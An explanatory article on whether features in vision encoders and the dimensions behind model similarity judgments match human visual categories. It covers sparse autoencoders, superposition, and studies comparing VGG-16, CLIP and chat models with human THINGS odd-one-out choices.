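# Testing whether features in vision encoders match human visual categories

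## What is a feature in a vision encoder, and what would it mean for it to match a human category?

A vision encoder is the part of an AI model that turns an image into vectors, lists of numbers that the rest of the model can work with. Image classifiers, robot controllers and chat assistants that accept pictures all depend on one. The numbers are unlabeled, so researchers interpret them using a sparse autoencoder, which splits each vector into simpler pieces called features. Many of these features look familiar. One fires (takes a value above zero) on blue feathers, another on sand, and another on traffic lights. These examples don't establish that the model has the same categories as people. Testing that requires a clear idea of what a feature is and what would count as a match.

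### From image to patch vectors

Most current encoders are vision transformers (ViTs), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The model first cuts the picture into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values. The same learned matrix turns each patch's values into its first vector, which in the common ViT-Base size also happens to have 768 entries. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's position in the picture, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence.

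The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between patches, and a small network then processes every vector separately. The output is still one vector per patch, but each vector now also contains information from other patches. For example, the vector for a piece of wing may carry information about the beak. The class token ends up as a summary of the whole image.

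This architecture leaves open what the vectors should capture. Training decides that, and five kinds of encoder recur in the research on features:

- Supervised ViTs learn to predict labels that people have assigned, typically the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection.
- CLIP learns from images with captions: it brings an image's vector close to that of its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch.
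- SigLIP learns from the same kind of pairs, but with the loss from *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), which treats every image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question.
- DINOv2 uses neither labels nor captions. A "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network on other views of the same image.
- DINOv3, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, built at Meta, scales this up and adds "Gram anchoring", a training step that stops the similarities between patches from degrading over a long run.

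Human categories influence these models in different ways. A supervised ViT is trained to predict them, while CLIP and SigLIP learn them from the words in captions. For the DINO models, the only human contribution is the choice of pictures, which still reflects what interests people enough to photograph. DINOv3's 1.689 billion training images, for example, come from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). A dog feature is therefore less surprising in a supervised ViT than in DINOv3.

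### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The natural place to start looking for a category is a single neuron, which in the output of a ViT-Base is one of the 768 entries. This sometimes works but often doesn't. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images made to excite the neuron showed separately recognizable whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting a subtle shape common to all of them. A neuron that fires for several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

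The number of concepts a neuron responds to depends partly on how the person counting groups them. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports one neuron that responds to donuts and carrots, which are clearly two concepts, and another that responds to airplanes and airports, which could count as two concepts or as one, "aviation".

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation called the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the vector space instead of its own neuron. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of the features it overlaps with, which is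 called interference.

The arrangement works well if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share one number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A positive *h* means that the first is present, a negative *h* means that the second is, and zero means that neither is. This reading is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each feature appears independently in one image in a hundred, both appear together in one image in ten thousand.

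A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for superposition, because a rotation can also produce one. Suppose two features each align with their own neuron, and the whole space is then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but Shi and colleagues point out that the two feature directions are still perpendicular. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions other causes of polysemanticity, including noise during training. Whether the cause is rotation or superposition, the practical advice is to look for directions rather than individual neurons.

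### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to pull interpretable features out of a small language model, and others then carried the method over to images. The vision encoder itself stays frozen. The SAE takes one of its vectors, *x*, and computes

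$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b .$$

The first equation is the SAE's own encoder. It subtracts an offset *b*, scores the result against every feature, and passes the scores through a function σ that sets negative scores to zero. The result, *z*, lists how strongly each feature fires. The second equation, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum: each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature, and *z* supplies the weights. The columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimize

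$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and *S* is a penalty that grows as more features fire, usually the sum of their strengths (the L1 norm). The constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

Many vision studies use a variant called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest entries of *z*, setting the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features in advance. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives another reason for using TopK: the L1 penalty pushes every feature's strength towards zero, even when the feature should be active.

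In a toy example, the vectors have three entries and the dictionary has four features, so the features cannot all be perpendicular to one another. The offsets are zero, the encoder scores each feature by its overlap with the vector, and *K* is 2. A patch from a photo of a blue jay has the vector *x* = (1.5, 0.1, 1.2).

| Feature | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "blue feathers" | (1, 0, 0) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
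| 2, "bark" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3, "blurred leaves" | (0, 0, 1) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 4, "sky" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.98 | 0 |

The decoder adds 1.5 times the first direction to 1.2 times the third and gets (1.5, 0, 1.2), with a squared error of 0.01. Feature 4 scored 0.98 even though the patch contains no sky, almost entirely because its direction is partly aligned with that of feature 1. This is interference, and TopK removes it here. If the decoder had used all four scores, the reconstruction would have been (2.09, 0.88, 1.2), which is much less accurate.

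Real dictionaries are much larger. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained TopK SAEs with *K* = 38 and 7,680 features on the patch vectors of about 1.28 million ImageNet images. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used 24,576 features and a sparsity penalty.

The SAE's calculation uses the four columns and four strengths in the table, and changing the features' names would not affect it. The training objective doesn't refer to people or their concepts either. It favors directions that help reconstruct many vectors with few active features. If the vision encoder gives similar vectors to lamps and to street scenes, one direction may serve for both. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) formalize this point in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.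 They regard three conditions as at most necessary for human-interpretable features: the dictionary has more features than dimensions, its directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few features are active at a time. Meeting all three doesn't guarantee that anyone can interpret the dictionary. The usual quality scores for SAEs can't replace a direct test either, since the same study found that most of them do not agree with one another.

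Even when the vectors contain a human concept, the dictionary's features may not match it one to one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "striped belly", which can split into one feature for the stripes and another for the belly region. Two things that usually appear together can also merge into a single feature.

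*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines "concept" broadly enough to include concepts specific to machines, but notes that most research concentrates on those that people readily understand. Because of this selection effect, the examples in papers are a poor guide to what a typical feature looks like.

### Three things "match" can mean

Researchers who report that a feature matches a human category have measured at least three different things.

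Some studies count images. Klotz and colleagues record whether a feature fires on each image and whether human annotators marked an attribute as present, then compare the two. Their basic score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of marked images on which the feature fires). If 100 photos in a collection show a bird with a striped belly, and a feature fires on 80 photos, 60 of which show one, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6, and F1 is about 0.67. The score would be the same if, in those 60 photos, the feature were responding to reeds behind the bird instead of its striped belly.

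A second group of studies tests whether the model orders objects by similarity as people do, for example by placing a beagle closer to a wolf than to a teapot. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) takes this approach with 162 models and 22,248 object images. It reduces each model's table of similarities to 50 non-negative dimensions and uses those to predict human similarity judgments. These dimensions come from the similarities between objects, whereas SAE features come from a dictionary trained to reconstruct vectors. Agreement with human similarity judgments is a property of the whole vector space. Rotating that space, as in the 45-degree example, changes what every neuron responds to but leaves every similarity the same. A model can therefore order objects just as people do and still have no single unit that a person could name.

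The last meaning concerns whether a person can understand the feature, more than whether it fits an existing category. Colin and colleagues show participants nine images that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps of where it fires, and a synthetic image that activates it. Participants then either click where they expect the feature to fire in a new image or describe what it stands for. They can do well at these tasks even when the feature doesn't correspond to any category they already had. For example, the "high-low frequency detectors" that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, which often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. Hardly anyone has a word for this pattern, but it is easy to learn. Conversely, a feature might track an annotated attribute across a whole collection of images but fire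 in a corner of the image where no one would think to click.

### Three explanations of a legible feature

Suppose the images that activate a feature most strongly all show birds with striped bellies, and a labeler, the person or model who names features, calls it "striped belly". The label may name a shared concept, meaning that the encoder draws the distinction where people do, on new and altered images as well as on these. The label may instead reflect a regularity of the image set. For example, the striped birds in the collection may tend to stand among reeds, and the feature may respond to the reeds. Olah and colleagues note that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". Or the label may be a labeler projection, which comes from the labeler's own concepts and does not describe what the feature responds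 to at all.

The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | Shared concept | Regularity of the image set | Labeler projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images | The name holds across species, settings and drawing styles | The name holds in similar collections and fails where stripes and reeds part ways | The name fails on ordinary images that the labeler had not seen |
| Edited images | Removing the stripes switches the feature off | Removing the reeds does; removing the stripes does not | Neither edit has a dependable effect |
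| Other labelers | They settle on the same name | They may well do so too, since they see the same birds | Names shift with the labeler's vocabulary and the images on show |
| Random features | Few or none pass the same tests | Some match, where the regularity is strong | They attract equally convincing names |

Trying a feature on new images is the easiest of these tests, and it can be decisive. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then searched DINOv2 for a counterpart and found a feature that also fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps. The researchers had projected the label "Brazil" onto this feature because they had used pictures of Brazil to find it. The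 CLIP feature passed a harder test, though only on a handful of images that the researchers chose themselves.

Edited images can separate properties that nearly always occur together, which a larger collection of images cannot do. For this purpose, Klotz and colleagues built pairs of bird pictures that differ in a single attribute. Editing the feature instead of the image is a different experiment. When Stevens and colleagues turned down a "blue feathers" feature inside CLIP, the classifier's answer for a photo of a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This is good evidence that the classifier uses the feature, but weaker evidence that "blue feathers" is the right name for it, since a feature for blue things in general could have produced the same change.

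Agreement among labelers is the least informative of the four. It is evidence against a label being one person's projection, but people who share a language and have looked at the same nine photos can all make the same mistake. They will also agree just as readily on a regularity as on a concept.

The border between the first two explanations is also less sharp than it looks in the table. Human categories rest on regularities too. Feathers, beaks and wings occur together, which is much of the reason we have the word "bird". A shared concept differs in that it still applies when an accidental regularity of one image collection no longer holds. This is a matter of degree, and a feature may pass that test on photographs but fail it on drawings.

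Comparing with random features helps avoid a different error, which is crediting training with a match that would have occurred without it. Among thousands of features, one will fit almost any attribute fairly well by chance, and the best chance fit improves as the dictionary grows. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an SAE with random weights before comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

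## Do the dimensions behind a model's similarity judgments match those behind people's?

When someone looks at a feature's strongest images and names it, that person's own concepts influence the result. Similarity judgments avoid this problem because people only say which objects are alike, without seeing the model or its features. Researchers then work out which properties of the objects would explain the choices, do the same for a model, and check whether the two sets of properties match. Two teams made such comparisons, drawing on the same photographs and human data. Their papers first circulated in 2024 and appeared in the same issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2025. One team found that models rely on appearance more than people do, and the other found that they rely on it less.

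### The photographs and the judgments

The photographs come from THINGS, a database of 26,107 images of 1,854 objects. Its makers chose the objects to represent things that have a name in American English and can be photographed. The objects are categorized at the basic level, the one people prefer when naming things ("dog" rather than "animal" or "beagle"). *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* gives dog, car, spaghetti and foot as typical cases. The database also sorts the objects into 27 broader categories, such as vehicles and food.

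In the triplet odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million of these choices, collected online from 12,340 people, with one photograph per object. Picking the odd one out pairs the other two objects, and whether two objects are paired depends partly on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) illustrates this with tomato and milk. People may pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, which is closer to milk. Averaging the choices over many third objects shows how similar two objects are in general, without asking people for numerical ratings.

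The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the 4.70 million choices cover less than half a percent of them. That is enough only if a moderate number of properties accounts for most choices. Some evidence suggests that it does. Hebart and colleagues predicted from an earlier set of 1.46 million choices that 4.5 to 5 million would yield about 66.5 properties, and the full set yielded 66.

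People often disagree, which limits how well any theory can predict a single choice. Suppose ten people see the same triplet and seven pick the car. A model that always predicts "car" is right seven times out of ten, and no other rule does better. The noise ceiling is this best possible score averaged over many triplets. For the THINGS choices, two estimates of the ceiling are 68.74% and 67.67%, while guessing gives 33.3%.

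When the same person answered the same triplet again, the ceiling rose to 86.34%. This figure is probably too high, because the repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their answers. Still, the gap suggests that some of the disagreement between people reflects consistent differences rather than carelessness. "Human" dimensions derived from these data therefore describe a group, and may not match exactly how any one person judges objects.

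### From choices to dimensions

The original method for finding the properties is Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE). It gives every object a short list of numbers, none of them negative. Each position in the list is a dimension, and the number there shows how strongly the object has the property in question. To get the similarity of two objects, SPoSE takes the dot product of their lists: it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The probability that people pair objects *i* and *j*, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is then

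$$p(\{i,j\}\mid\{i,j,k\}) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}} .$$

In an example with only two dimensions, suppose the cat has the list (2, 0), the dog (1.5, 0) and the car (0, 2). The dot product of cat and dog is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0 = 3, and the other two pairs both give 0. Since *e*³ is about 20.1 and *e*⁰ is 1, the probability that people pair cat and dog is 20.1 / (20.1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.91. SPoSE predicts that about 91 people in 100 will pick the car as the odd one out, and four or five will pick each of the animals.

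SPoSE finds these lists by starting with random numbers and adjusting them to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If the dog had started at (0.2, 0.9), its dot product would have been 0.4 with the cat and 1.8 with the car, and the probability of pairing cat and dog would have been only 0.17. Each time a person paired them anyway, the fitting would have pushed the dog's first number up and its second number down. A penalty on the sum of all the numbers also pulls them towards zero unless they help with prediction. This makes the lists sparse, with only a few substantial entries for each object.

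Rotating the axes leaves every similarity unchanged, so the similarities alone can't determine the axes. The ban on negative numbers rules out most rotations. A 45-degree rotation of the example would preserve all three dot products, but it would turn the car's list into (−1.41, 1.41), which SPoSE does not allow. Because the constraint mostly fixes the axes, it is reasonable to ask what each one stands for. Researchers answer that afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest values on it.

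With 66 dimensions, SPoSE predicts 64.13% of human choices, not far below the noise ceiling. The dimensions include "animal-related" and "colorful". An earlier, smaller set of choices had produced 49 dimensions. The larger set split some of these, including one that had mixed plants with the color green.

*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) addresses two weaknesses of SPoSE. SPoSE's L1 penalty shrinks values that should stay large, as it does in sparse autoencoders, and SPoSE uses an arbitrary cutoff to decide which weak dimensions to drop. VICE instead assumes that each value is either practically zero (the "spike") or drawn from a wide range (the "slab"). It learns an average and an uncertainty for each value, and drops any dimension on which five or fewer objects have a value confidently above zero. Its dimensions are more consistent across repeated runs than SPoSE's. The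 number of dimensions still depends on the method, since SPoSE produced 66 and VICE later produced 68 from the same 4.7 million choices.

### Giving a model the same test

An image classifier doesn't output similarity judgments, so in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) computed them for VGG-16, a 2014 network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. For any three photographs, they took the vectors from the layer just before the classification output and calculated the dot product of each pair. The pair with the largest dot product counted as the most similar, and the remaining photograph as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million random triplets from 24,102 THINGS photographs, 13 per object, and then used VICE to fit dimensions to these computed choices as well as to the human ones.

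The procedure differs slightly from the test that people took, because a network's computed choice never varies. If the other two dot products were 0, it would pair cat and dog every time, whether their dot product was 3 or 0.1.

Researchers can run the test more literally with a chat model, by giving it the three objects and telling it to pick one. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, and also checked whether computing choices from vectors gives the same result. The results differed for Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts images. The researchers built one table of similarities among 48 objects from the model's written answers and another from its vision encoder's vectors, and the two tables correlated at only 0.38. The written answers agreed with people fairly well (0.70), and the encoder's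 vectors agreed much less (0.42).

A chat model can therefore give humanlike answers even if its vision encoder is less humanlike. The language part of the model probably makes up much of the difference, because it contains information about what objects are and what people do with them. The encoder's own vectors are better evidence than the chat model's answers for whether the encoder has human categories.

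### Comparing two tables of similarities

Correlating tables in this way is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each system, researchers list the similarity of every object to every other object in a square table. Both halves of the table contain the same numbers, so they keep only the entries above the diagonal, which for 1,854 objects is about 1.7 million pairs, and correlate one system's entries with the other's. Mahner and colleagues defined the similarity of two objects as the probability of pairing them, averaged over every possible companion *k*:

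$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{m-2}\sum_{k\neq i,j} p(\{i,j\}\mid\{i,j,k\}),$$

where *m* is the number of objects.

RSA can compare any two systems because it doesn't require matching one system's neurons with the other's. But it yields a single number, which doesn't reveal what properties produce the similarities. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* that a dog may resemble a cow more than a car because dogs and cows are both alive, because they are both natural, or because of their size or shape, and the similarity table looks the same in each case. Their simulations also show that RSA tends to miss properties that contribute little to overall similarity. Whether an encoder has or lacks a minor human category could therefore have little effect on the score.

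### Similar choices, different dimensions

The similarity tables for people and VGG-16 had a correlation of 0.55, a moderate agreement. VICE produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people, but the dimensions themselves could still differ.

Mahner and colleagues asked twelve participants to label the network's dimensions. They showed each dimension as a grid of 30 images, with the highest-valued images in the top row and lower-valued ones below, down to the 32nd percentile. This range gives a better picture of a dimension than its extreme examples alone. Participants could write up to five labels for each dimension. For the human dimensions, the researchers reused labels from an earlier study. Two experts from the laboratory then judged whether each dimension was semantic (about what an object is or is for), visual (about color, shape or texture), mixed or unclear, without knowing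 whether it came from people or a network. They agreed 82% of the time, and another rater settled the remaining cases.

People relied mostly on semantic dimensions, while VGG-16 relied much more than people did on visual and mixed ones. Some of the network's dimensions looked related to food or technology, but others were visual, such as "round", "green" and "stringy", or mixed, such as "green and organic". The network's dimensions were also harder to interpret. Those that the raters could make no sense of accounted for 8.02% of the variance in its embedding, compared with 3.83% in the human one.

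The same visual bias appeared in ResNet50, DenseNet, Barlow Twins and CLIP. The CLIP result is the most informative because captions mostly name what is in a picture, so training on them might be expected to favor meaning over appearance. CLIP still showed the bias, though less strongly than VGG-16.

The researchers then matched each human dimension to the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly across all the objects. Correlations reached 0.80 for the best pairs and declined gradually from there. To see how many dimensions the overall agreement depended on, they added the network's dimensions one at a time, starting with the best matched, and recalculated the similarity table at each step. It took 40 dimensions to reach 95% of the variance. That must mean 95% of what the full set achieves, because a correlation of 0.55 means the network and people share only about 30% of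 the variance. The agreement therefore comes from many partial matches rather than a few shared concepts.

Mahner and colleagues also examined individual choices by removing one dimension at a time and measuring how much the probability of the choice changed. In the example with the cat, the dog and the car, removing the first dimension makes every dot product zero and lowers the probability of pairing the animals from 0.91 to 0.33, while removing the second changes nothing, so the choice depends on the first dimension. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for human choices, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for VGG-16's. In a sizable fraction of the triplets, people and the network picked the same object based on different dimensions.

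For people, this method identifies what the fitted model depends on, which may differ from a person's actual reason. But it shows that matching choices are weak evidence of a shared concept. Given a lemon, a banana and a truck, one system can leave out the truck because the others are fruit, and another because the others are yellow. A lemon, a green banana and a yellow truck would separate them, because the second system would leave out the banana instead.

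### An "animal" dimension with cages in it

For labeled features, the most important result is how well VGG-16's dimensions fit their labels. Mahner and colleagues first checked this with three standard techniques. These need a dimension's value for new images, which VICE does not supply, so the researchers trained a linear regression to predict each dimension from the network's activations. The regression explained more than 75% of the variance for every dimension, and more than 85% for most.

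- **Heatmaps.** A method called Grad-CAM marks the parts of a photograph that most influence a dimension. The marked parts fitted the labels.
- **Generated images.** The researchers used an image generator, StyleGAN-XL, to search for pictures that push a dimension's value as high as possible. The pictures showed what the labels had led them to expect.
- **Edited images.** They turned a white toilet black, made a set of bottles more curved and changed the background of a manhole. The dimensions for color, shape and so on largely rose or fell as predicted.

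Mahner and colleagues then compared the network's dimensions with their closest human counterparts, image by image, where many studies of features would have accepted the labels. In the "animal" pair, the images with high values on both dimensions did show animals. But some animals scored high on the human dimension and very low on the network's, and the network's dimension also had high values for cages, mesh and various natural objects. The "string" pair had the same problem. The human dimension was limited to things that look like string, while the network's included other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

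The three techniques missed this because none of them searches the whole collection for animals with low values or other things with high ones. A heatmap explains the value of an image that someone has already selected. The image generator moves towards the dimension's maximum, where it produces animals. Edits change the property in the label, so they can confirm that the property matters but not that nothing else does. The comparison with people finds the errors because it provides an independent value for every object, and the errors are the objects whose model and human values differ most.

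A made-up example shows how large the errors can be. Suppose a dimension has a value of 2.0 for 100 photographs of furry animals, 0.1 for 40 photographs of fish and snakes, and 1.2 for 30 photographs of cages. The label "animal" passes every check, since the 30 highest images all show animals, the heatmaps highlight fur, the generator produces furry creatures, and painting out the animal lowers the value. But if the dimension counts as active above 1.0, it misses 40 of the 140 animals and includes 30 cages, for a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.71.

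A simple list of which photographs contain animals would also have revealed such errors, but with human similarity judgments, nobody has to decide in advance that "animal" is the property worth listing.

It remains unclear why the cages were there. Photographs of animals often include cages and wire fences, so the network may have learned that association from its training images. Or the dimension may respond to a fine, repetitive texture that mesh shares with fur and scales. Testing it on a kitchen sieve, which has mesh but no connection with animals, would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the label approximately describes the dimension, which follows animals much of the time, but the top images make the label look exact.

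The wording of the instructions doesn't explain the result. The human participants were told to judge the object, while the network's vectors reflect the whole photograph, including any cage, which could have made the comparison unfair. Mahner and colleagues tested this by giving 300 triplets to two new groups, one told to focus on the object and the other on the entire image. The two groups' choices had a consistency of 0.872 with each other, practically the same as the 0.874 within the object group. People may concentrate on the object whatever they are told, but that would be a real difference between people and the network.

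### Chat models and meaning

Du and colleagues gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models of a different kind: ChatGPT-3.5, which received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received the photographs. They then used SPoSE to derive dimensions from each model's answers, keeping 66 per model to match the number in people. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human one.

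Both models' dimensions were more semantic than people's, the opposite of the result for VGG-16. The chat models lacked the dimensions people have for red, white and black. ChatGPT instead made finer distinctions of meaning, with separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. Gemini sometimes divided the human dimensions differently. For example, it split "fluid-related" into fluids and containers, and merged "animal-related" and "disgusting" into a dimension for insects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found a similar pattern in LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model. Its vectors predicted human choices with accuracy below the noise ceiling and differed from human representations on the more visual dimensions.

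The two results from 2025 are compatible because people fall between VGG-16 and the chat models on this scale. The vectors of a classifier such as VGG-16 mostly reflect how a photograph looks. ChatGPT was given only words. Gemini was given the photographs, but it may have identified each object and then compared general facts about those kinds of objects, in which case the color of the particular object would hardly matter. The difference between Qwen2-VL's written answers and its encoder's vectors fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

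Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as sharing "fundamental similarities" with human ones. That holds for broad groupings such as animals, food and technology, but the count of 42 matching dimensions overstates the agreement. A correlation of 0.4 means that two dimensions share only 16% of their variance. VGG-16's "animal" dimension correlated highly with a human dimension but still included cages. Du and colleagues' labels are also less independent than those in the VGG-16 study, because ten of the paper's authors proposed them and the lead authors chose the final ones.

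In the study, Gemini's 66 dimensions correctly predicted 63.4% of Gemini's own choices, not people's, which is 85.9% of the noise ceiling of 73.8%. That score includes the 33.3% that guessing would get right. Gemini's dimensions cover about 74% of the range between chance and the noise ceiling, while the human dimensions cover about 91% of the equivalent range for people. Gemini's dimensions therefore miss more of its consistent behavior than the human dimensions miss of people's.

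In a follow-up from the same group, *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with people directly. They gave 453,642 triplets to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a newer open model. They compared its answers with the human choices when it answered immediately, when it first reasoned step by step in writing, and after further training on human choices with written reasons attached.

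| Qwen3-VL model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Even the trained models fall about 12 points short of the 68.7% noise ceiling. SPoSE does better with 66 numbers per object, but it has an advantage because researchers fitted those numbers to human choices about the same objects. The method of asking affected agreement more than model size did. The largest model was only slightly better than guessing when it answered without written reasoning, and adding written reasoning raised agreement by 18 points. A single percentage for how "humanlike" a chat model is therefore means little without a description of how the model was asked.

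E and colleagues also tried telling the 4B model which human dimension best explained each choice. Its agreement with people's choices fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, although Du and colleagues had suggested that such hints would bring models closer to people. A model can apparently use the word for a dimension in a sentence without applying that dimension to objects as people do.

The same kind of model looks closer to people when measured with RSA. Qwen2.5-VL's similarity table for 48 objects correlated with the human table at 0.73 before training and 0.81 after, even though the model matched only 57% and 59% of individual choices in a separate sample of about 75,600 triplets. Each entry in the table is an average over many triplets, so a model can get many single triplets wrong and still get the broad pattern right. The 0.73 for Qwen2.5-VL and the 0.55 for VGG-16 can't be used to rank the two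 models fairly, because the first comes from 48 objects and a model's written answers, and the second from 1,854 objects and dimensions fitted to a network's vectors.

### How far the results reach

VGG-16, already old when Mahner and colleagues studied it, is a convolutional network that learned from labels alone and lacks the patch vectors of a modern vision transformer. The four additional networks support the finding of a visual bias, but the errors with cages and mesh come from VGG-16, and from a few pairs of dimensions that the researchers examined closely. These examples don't establish how often such errors occur among all 70 dimensions or in newer encoders. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, raters judged 1,059 dimensions.

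The division into visual and semantic dimensions depends on very few raters. Mahner and colleagues checked it with a text embedding, a set of vectors derived from words alone, because words should predict semantic dimensions better than visual ones. The check reproduced the raters' division with up to 90% balanced accuracy for the human dimensions. This is reassuring, but the check left out the mixed dimensions, which are an important part of the difference between people and networks.

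Each THINGS photograph centers on one nameable object, so the judgments don't cover actions or relations between objects, such as one resting on another. Because the triplets are random, they rarely contain three animals, let alone three dogs. The task therefore mainly measures coarse-grained alignment, meaning agreement with human similarity judgments across broad categories. It is a much weaker test of fine-grained alignment, which is agreement on small visual differences within a category. Hebart and colleagues found that tripling the number of choices improved predictions of similarity within categories for seven of eight other datasets, but only by 0.04 on average. An encoder could do well on THINGS and still group birds or skin lesions in ways that experts wouldn't recognize.

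Finally, these dimensions are not SAE features. VICE summarizes the 4,096 activations in VGG-16's penultimate layer as 70 dimensions that reproduce choices among objects, whereas an SAE has thousands of features. A dimension that covers both animals and cages might correspond to two SAE features, one for each, in which case the mixture would come from compressing the activations into 70 dimensions. An SAE feature labeled "animal" could also contain the same mixture. The VGG-16 study doesn't show which is more common, but its method can be applied to SAE features. Researchers can rank all the images by a feature, rank them again by a human measure that wasn't used to choose the feature's label, and inspect the images on which the two rankings differ most.

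## Are the features that many models share the ones people recognize?

A dimension found in a single network could be an accident of the method, or its meaning could come from the person who named it. Both explanations are much less likely if the same dimension appears in many networks that differ in design and training. It may still come from the images, because models that process similar photographs can learn the same regularities whether or not people would recognize them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* measured which dimensions recur in 162 models and then asked people what they saw in those dimensions. SAE features are harder to study this way because they often change even when researchers only retrain the dictionary.

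### Matching dimensions across 162 models

The models include 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, and their training used labels, captions or images alone. The researchers ran each model on 12 photographs of each of the 1,854 THINGS objects and took the vectors from the layer just before the output. They converted the distance between the vectors *z* of two photographs into a similarity between 0 and 1:

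$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The constant σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The best σ was usually 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance between photographs. At 0.5, two photographs at the median distance get a similarity of 0.14, and two that are half as far apart get 0.61. The table of similarities therefore mostly records which photographs are close neighbors.

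The next step, symmetric non-negative matrix factorization, approximates this table as *S* ≈ *WW*ᵀ. *W* has no negative entries, a row for each photograph and 50 columns, each of which is a dimension. As in SPoSE, the similarity of two photographs is the dot product of their rows, but this method fits the similarities themselves rather than odd-one-out choices. Every dimension from every model is a list of values for the same 22,248 photographs, so the researchers could compare dimensions directly.

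The agreement *s* between two dimensions is the square of their cosine similarity. For each pair of models, an algorithm found the one-to-one matching of dimensions with the highest total agreement. Without the one-to-one rule, some dimensions would have been the best match for several others, while 43% would have matched nothing.

Lists without negative numbers overlap a little even if they are unrelated. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the photographs of one model 1,000 times, repeated the matching each time, and took the 95th percentile of the resulting agreement as a threshold *a*. The universality score of dimension *k* in model *m* is its corrected agreement, averaged over the 161 other models:

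$$u_{m,k} = \frac{1}{161}\sum_{m'\neq m}\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-a}{1-a}\right).$$

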